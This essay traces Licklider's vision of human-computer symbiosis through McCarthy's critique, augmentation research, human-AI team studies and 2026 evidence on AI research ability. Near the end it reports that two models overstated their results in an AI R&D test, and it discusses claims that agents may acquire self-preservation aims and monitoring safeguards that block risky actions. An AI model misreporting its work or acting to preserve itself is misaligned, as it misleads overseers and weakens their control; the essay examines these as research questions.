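In his chapter "Computers and Government", Licklider returned to the question of who would benefit from computers. The chapter appeared in *The Computer Age* (Dertouzos and Moses, 1979), a collection of essays looking twenty years ahead, though later writers often date the chapter to 1980. He wanted decisions about computing to serve the public interest, and he wanted to go further by "giving the public itself the means to enter into the decision-making processes".

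Plurality's *The Lost Dao*, part of an online book about technology and democracy, summarises the chapter's two scenarios. In the bad one, monopolistic companies dominate computing and stifle its potential, while in the good one, society mobilises to make computing support democracy.

Licklider foresaw that, under corporate control, government would fall behind the technology its citizens use and become unable to regulate or enforce the law. Its statistics would become inaccurate and irrelevant, surveillance would be pervasive, and the public would distrust the state. Companies would exploit their monopolies, control the places where people speak and argue, and keep information in separate stores, which would waste much of the value of a network. Misinformation would spread and creative professions would lose their standing. This is Plurality's summary, and its wording may make the list sound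 more modern than the original.

Licklider wrote that nobody could conclude that computerisation was good for people until they had resolved questions of security, privacy, preparedness, participation and brittleness. He was not fully confident that the United States would resolve them, but he thought it more likely to succeed than any other country. He therefore doubted that the United States would do as much for mankind by exporting computers as by trying to "figure out what kind of future it really wants" and then build the technology for it.

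Details of the good scenario survive in *Comments on Licklider's paper* (McCarthy, 1976), in which John McCarthy, Licklider's old colleague from BBN, attacked it. McCarthy wrote in November 1976, about three years before the book appeared, and was almost certainly reading a draft of the published chapter. He did not give the paper's title, but he quoted from a "Scenario 1" and a "Scenario 2", and from a discussion of "programation", a rare word that also appears in the chapter, spelled with a double m.

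In the draft's Scenario 2, the government organises all the capabilities of society to develop networking. This produces the "Multinet", which combines communication, databases, computing and the monitoring of transactions. It has replaced the post for letters, the dial telephone for conversations, stand-alone computer systems, and most filing cabinets and libraries. Licklider also imagined rules written into both legislation and software. He suggested that people might in time regard these rules like physical laws, which nobody can break and nobody complains about.

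### McCarthy against the Multinet

McCarthy agreed that computers could greatly improve government, but he objected on economic grounds that the Multinet bundled services that did not belong together. Some services are natural monopolies, meaning that one supplier can provide them more cheaply than several could. McCarthy thought that carrying raw information and providing a national telephone directory might be natural monopolies, but that computing services and the devices people attach to the network were not. Where a monopoly was unavoidable, he preferred a regulated private company to a government department.

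McCarthy's best example was electronic mail. A company could already sell a terminal that dialled another terminal for less than $1,000. A local call cost less than a stamp, and a call across the country after 11 p.m. cost 21 cents. Yet the *New York Times* had proposed giving electronic mail to the Postal Service. Licklider's draft also suggested that home computers needed government "fostering", but McCarthy pointed out that a private industry was already selling dozens of products through hundreds of shops.

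McCarthy's deeper objection was political. Licklider seemed to treat government as the collective wisdom of society, but McCarthy wrote that in every actual society, groups fight over the law to gain wealth and power. There was little reason to expect laws made this way to be as impartial as the laws of physics. A government also needs the authority to forbid people to go their own way if it is to coordinate an activity, so McCarthy wanted Licklider to state exactly which powers he had in mind. This is a serious difficulty for the Multinet. When an interest group shapes a law to serve itself, citizens can evade the law, challenge it or persuade an official to bend it, but all of these become harder once the rule is also built into the software.

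McCarthy was less persuasive about the dangers of leaving computing alone. He complained that the draft predicted disaster without giving a single example, and he saw nothing in Scenario 1 worse than some missed opportunities. His complaint is hard to reconcile with the list of harms in the published chapter. Licklider may have added to the list after reading such criticism, or McCarthy may have been unimpressed by it. McCarthy also thought that Licklider exaggerated how much crime poor secrecy would allow, and he blamed an "obsession with security" for the high cost of Multics, an earlier time-sharing system.

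McCarthy, an AI researcher, proposed that the government put every document the public had a right to see into files that anyone could reach by telephone, and that it stop asking people for information it already held. Each agency that made policy would run a program to answer questions about its rules and the reasons for them. Officials would handle the questions the program could not answer, so that a person whom a rule treated unjustly could always reach somebody with the power to make an exception. McCarthy thought that achieving this in full would require major advances in artificial intelligence. Licklider, though he advocated man-computer partnership, had imagined rules that nobody could escape.

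### The case for the warnings

Plurality defends Licklider by pointing to the history of the internet since the 1990s. By 2000, most of the few people who knew of his warnings assumed that the good scenario had come about. The book argues that this success was hollow, because public investment in the network's basic protocols dried up before anyone had built shared systems for identity, payment or the exchange of data. Google and Facebook provided identity systems instead, PayPal and Stripe handled payments, and Amazon and Microsoft rented out the shared computing that Licklider had wanted his contractors to provide for one another in 1963. IBM, the company he feared most, failed to keep up, but other companies took the place he had expected it to hold.

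This is good evidence that Licklider had identified a real danger, and evidence against McCarthy's view that unplanned development would mean only some missed opportunities. Plurality's account of why Licklider spoke up is less certain. It describes him as responding in 1980 to the rise of small-government conservatism and to the amendments of the early 1970s that restricted ARPA to defence research. If McCarthy was reading a draft in 1976, the amendments are the more likely influence, especially as Licklider had just spent a year running IPTO under them.

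The historical record supports the Multinet much less. Surveillance was among the harms Licklider feared from corporate control, yet his remedy included a government network that monitored transactions. McCarthy saw great benefits in that monitoring, provided nobody abused the information, but a single state-run network would have made abuse easier. McCarthy's division between carriage and services fits fairly well with the early years described in *The Lost Dao*, when public money built the shared network and competing firms built on top of it. He gave less thought to what would happen if a few of those firms became very large.

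Plurality does not propose a Multinet. It contrasts the internet with Minitel, the French network that a government standardised from above, and praises how the Arpanet's researchers agreed on common standards by circulating proposals and inviting comments. Its other models include Wikipedia and open-source software, which volunteers largely maintain. These examples are closer to the voluntary cooperation that Licklider urged in his 1963 memo than to the government network he proposed in the 1970s.

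## Should computers assist people or act alone?

As director of IPTO, Licklider funded work on both machines meant to think alone and machines meant to help people think. Two of the researchers he funded each chose one of these approaches. John McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford worked on machines that would reason for themselves, while Douglas Engelbart's laboratory worked on extending what people could do. *Two computer scientists, two visions*, a profile of the pair by the consultancy Roland Berger, describes McCarthy's aim as replacing the human mind. It adds that Engelbart's aim also points to a world that needs fewer people, since each person can do more.

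### Machines that act alone

In "Programs with Common Sense", a paper he gave in 1958, McCarthy proposed a program called the advice taker. Its user would give it facts and a goal instead of a list of steps. If the user was at his desk, had a car at home and wanted to be at the airport, the program would deduce that he should walk to the car and drive. McCarthy wanted people to be able to improve such a program by telling it more, without knowing how it worked.

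Licklider's own figures are an argument for this goal. A researcher who still does all the thinking can work at most 6.7 times faster, no matter how well a computer helps with everything else. A machine that also does the thinking removes that limit, and many copies of it can work on problems that no expert has time for.

OpenAI adopted a similar goal in its 2018 charter, which defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter does not cite Licklider, and McCarthy's paper came before the 1960 essay. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that this goal now dominates Silicon Valley, partly for economic reasons and partly because of the culture of computer science. They oppose it but accept that automation is sometimes clearly good and that some people resist it out of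 narrow self-interest.

### Augmentation without an end date

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and solve it. A machine that produced a correct answer nobody could follow would not fully meet this definition, because it includes understanding.

Engelbart argued that intelligence seldom limits people. Somebody from a society without cars or telephones has the same brain as a city driver but cannot drive through traffic. The driver has what Engelbart called augmentation means: artifacts, language, methods and training. An improvement in any of these makes others possible, and he thought the total gain might compare with the change in personal travel since horses and sailing boats. He proposed starting with computer programming, so that each gain would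 speed up work on the next.

His main example is an architect at a screen three feet across, working with a computer "clerk". The architect enters the walls and floors, and the clerk redraws the building from any angle. The clerk calculates that one window will reflect sunlight strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

Engelbart cited Licklider's essay and credited it with making the most general clear case for using computers to assist people. He did not adopt its forecast that machines would surpass people. He wrote that improvement would continue until every discipline that could contribute to it had come to a standstill.

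Licklider and Engelbart disagreed more about how long people would be needed than about the machine's rank. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review that begins with Licklider, instead argues that Licklider wanted a "co-equal" teammate and Engelbart wanted a tool, and that designers have been divided ever since. That contrast is too neat, because although Licklider compared the computer to a colleague, he left the goals and the judging to people and gave the machine a secondary part in recognising what was relevant.

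Tong's best modern example of the tool tradition is the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who treats automation and human control as two separate scales and wants a lot of both. A digital camera, for example, adjusts for light and steadies the image automatically, while the photographer still controls the picture. This works well when a person can see at once whether the result is right, but it is harder to arrange when checking takes a specialist several days.

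Unger and Narayanan want AI systems that people can work with at every stage. They ask the reader to imagine that open-source software had never existed and that coding agents produced only finished programs in machine code. Engineers could use the programs but not read or change them, and the agents would replace the engineers instead of strengthening them. They think AI is in roughly this position in fields such as law and medicine, where there are few public records of how experts reach their results. They propose "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate work.

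They also want faster agents, because people can't hold a conversation with a partner who takes 20 minutes to answer each question. They place their view in the tradition of human-computer interaction, and their complaint closely resembles Licklider's complaint about the commander who waits a week for his printout.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes an economic case for using machines to assist people in Stanford HAI's *A Human-Centered Approach to the AI Revolution* (2022), without mentioning Licklider. He argues that automation can take over only tasks that people already do, whereas people with machines could do a much larger range of new things. This assumes that the new tasks will need people, but a machine that can do existing tasks alone may be able to do the new ones alone too.

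Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, partly allows for that. The keynote ends with a vision of people and AI sharing a "co-superintelligence", but it defends treating AI as a normal technology "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, breaks the pattern. That condition brings Narayanan closer to Licklider, whose interim lasts as long as people contribute something. An advantage of Licklider's position is that it can change as machines improve, one kind of work at a time, and it gives people no claim to a role they can no longer perform well.

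### Do teams beat machines alone?

Licklider predicted that a partnership between people and computers would do intellectual work much more effectively "than man alone". He had less reason to compare the partnership with a machine alone, because no machine of 1960 could do most of the work he had in mind. Researchers now make both comparisons, and they use the term "human-AI synergy" only when the team outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

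Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, teams beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better partner alone by 0.23. They outperformed the better partner when that was the person, but not when it was the AI. Teams did relatively well at creating content and badly at making decisions.

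Two of the experiments show the pattern. In one, people identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 90 per cent. In the other, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent.

A person can make a good machine's results worse by overruling it. Suppose the AI judges 100 reviews and gets 73 right. The person overrules it on 20 of them, but it was right about 12 of those and wrong about 8. The team loses 12 correct answers, gains 8 and ends with 69. On a yes-or-no question, overruling the machine helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases the person overrules. The bird-watchers were apparently good at picking such cases.

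These studies mostly tested older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. They gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, teams did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35.

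Although the later shortfall looks worse than the 2024 figure, it does not show that teams have declined, because its margin of error runs from 0.18 to 0.52. The experiments also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The authors checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. Teams came closer to synergy when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, as Licklider had proposed. This is the most useful finding for his argument, but the analysis was exploratory and cannot show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

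Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, trace the hope for synergy to Licklider. They think most systems fail because designers limit people to approving, overruling or deferring to a recommendation. They want designers to also consider who takes part in a decision, how well anyone can specify the problem, and whether the people involved keep their skills.

This explanation is plausible for many of the experiments, which gave people an already formulated question, whereas Licklider wanted help with finding the question. But where the AI is much more capable than the person, a simpler cause may be that the person has nothing to add. In that case, better design could bring the team up to the machine's level, but not beyond it.

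Chess players have already tested both arrangements. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he played a match in which both sides used computers. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who had machines of their own. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer alone. But engines kept improving, and the advantage of adding a person faded during the 2010s. Today, a player who overrules a leading engine is usually making a mistake.

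In chess, the interim in which people and computers work best together therefore continued for a decade or more after a machine beat the best human player. This supports distinguishing the point when machines can do the work from the point when people can no longer improve on what the machines do, which Licklider's forecast treated as one.

Chess is also close to the case where a human partner can add the least, because the rules and the goal never change and nobody has to work out what the question is. Players still study with engines because they want to play well themselves. This is augmentation in Engelbart's sense, and it has continued in chess after the end of Licklider's interim, the period when people and computers achieve more together than computers do alone.

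### The interim in 2026

In a recent example from mathematics, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem on 23 November 2026. The problem is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. In the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The three researchers verified, simplified and clarified those ideas.

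In Licklider's division of labour, people propose the hypotheses and the computer works out what follows. In this case the machine supplied the ideas, though people still judged the result, as he had expected. People had also stated the problem precisely long before, so the case does not show whether the machine could have found a question worth asking.

It is less clear whether this counts as symbiosis. People who only check a machine's proofs have much the same role as the operators of SAGE and similar systems. Licklider excluded those systems from symbiosis and suggested calling them "humanly extended machines". People who also simplify and explain the proofs have a different role, because they help others understand and use the ideas.

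Software gives a more mixed picture. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. That figure counts a brief correction the same as a complete change of plan, so it shows how often people were involved but not how much they added. Decrypt also reported that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The News International reported that by late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

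The research group Epoch AI tested AI's research ability more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed, which the models had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

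Researchers can tell a good idea from a bad one more easily in the spanning-tree problem than in Epoch AI's task. A proof is either correct or not, and a model can try many approaches cheaply. Training methods have to be tested in expensive experiments, so it matters much more that researchers choose the right ones and interpret the results honestly. On this evidence, Licklider's interim is ending for some well-defined problems, while people still add a great deal to open-ended research. The gap may close quickly, since the models Epoch AI tested were already not the newest when it published its results.

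### Is an assistant safer than an agent?

Licklider's essay appeared in March 1960. Two months later, in *Science*, his old mentor Norbert Wiener published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", which raised a danger Licklider had left out. Wiener observed that a program could already learn to beat its programmer at draughts. He wrote that such a machine might act too fast for anyone to step in before the damage was done, so people had better be sure that the purpose they put into it was the one they really wanted.

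Wiener gave the example of a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the scoring rules do not match what the country cares about, the machine may sacrifice the country's survival to win on points. Licklider wanted computers to keep pace with a battle, but Wiener saw that their speed could leave the commander no chance to correct them.

Wiener expected bad results wherever people coupled two agencies foreign to each other without fully communicating the purpose. His warning also applies to Licklider's symbiosis, which closely couples two dissimilar partners. But in symbiosis the person sees each result before choosing the next step, and so has many chances to notice that the machine has misunderstood.

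Yoshua Bengio and colleagues took the idea of limiting machines much further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argued that AI systems trained to imitate people or to earn rewards may acquire aims that nobody chose, including self-preservation. They proposed a "Scientist AI" without goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. The system could help researchers and check other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a safeguard would block the action if the chance was too high.

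Like Licklider's partnership, this would leave the goals and the actions to people, but the machine would also produce the hypotheses. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues defended a less demanding limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They argued that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control, so developers should not build systems that write and run their own code without human constraints.

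The writer Gwern Branwen had answered proposals of this kind with two arguments in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The first is that a firm whose program places trades will outpace a firm whose program advises a trader, so competition pushes people to remove the human step. The second is that agents will also tend to be more capable, because a program that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more than one that uses only what it is given.

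Laws or customers' demands could change the commercial incentives. The point about ability is harder to answer, because it applies even to a developer with no competitors. It is also easy to turn a system that only answers questions into an agent, by writing software that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal and then carries out that action. Together these arguments suggest that non-agentic AI will protect people only if its builders, and everyone else with access to it, keep it non-agentic, though neither argument shows that agents are safe.

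Some developers hope to make agents answerable instead. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, cites Licklider and uses "symbiotic agency" for an assistant that acts under a standing mandate its user can revoke. Such an assistant has to decide whether to act at all. If a warning from work, a health alert and a burst of family messages about a school event arrive together, it should identify which can wait. This is close to the OLIVER of 1968, but adds an explicit rule about authority. Ferreira also distinguishes the person who holds the mandate from the company that runs the agent and can shut it down. But the power to revoke a mandate is little use to a user who does not notice that the agent is serving him badly.

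That weakness affects every arrangement that relies on people to supervise machines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no means of doing it well. Long use of automation also weakens the critical thinking that checking requires. They want the developers of agents, and the organisations that deploy them, to help overseers keep practising their judgement. Their position paper draws on earlier research into automation. The experiments in *AutoAnalysis* cannot settle how serious the loss of critical thinking is, because Vaccaro and colleagues' estimates do not cover the long-term effect on skills.

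Stockman, in *Generative AI and the Ethical Risks Associated with Human-Computer Symbiosis*, goes further and suggests that people should sometimes not use generative AI at all. Stockman finds that Microsoft's claims for its Copilot assistant match what Licklider and Engelbart hoped for, citing a survey in which 70 per cent of 297 users said they were more productive. This evidence is marketing material, and people can feel productive while losing a skill. Stockman also likens writing a good prompt to the mental discipline that Licklider described, but Licklider saw that discipline in ordinary programming, not in symbiosis.

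The worry about lost skill nevertheless applies to Licklider's plan. He wanted to hand over the plotting and calculating that filled most of his day, and he assumed that his judgement would remain as good without them. Some of that judgement probably came from years of doing such work. The people who checked the machine's ideas in the spanning-tree paper could do so because they had learned their subject before machines could supply such ideas. A student who has only checked a machine's proofs may find it much harder to see when one is wrong.
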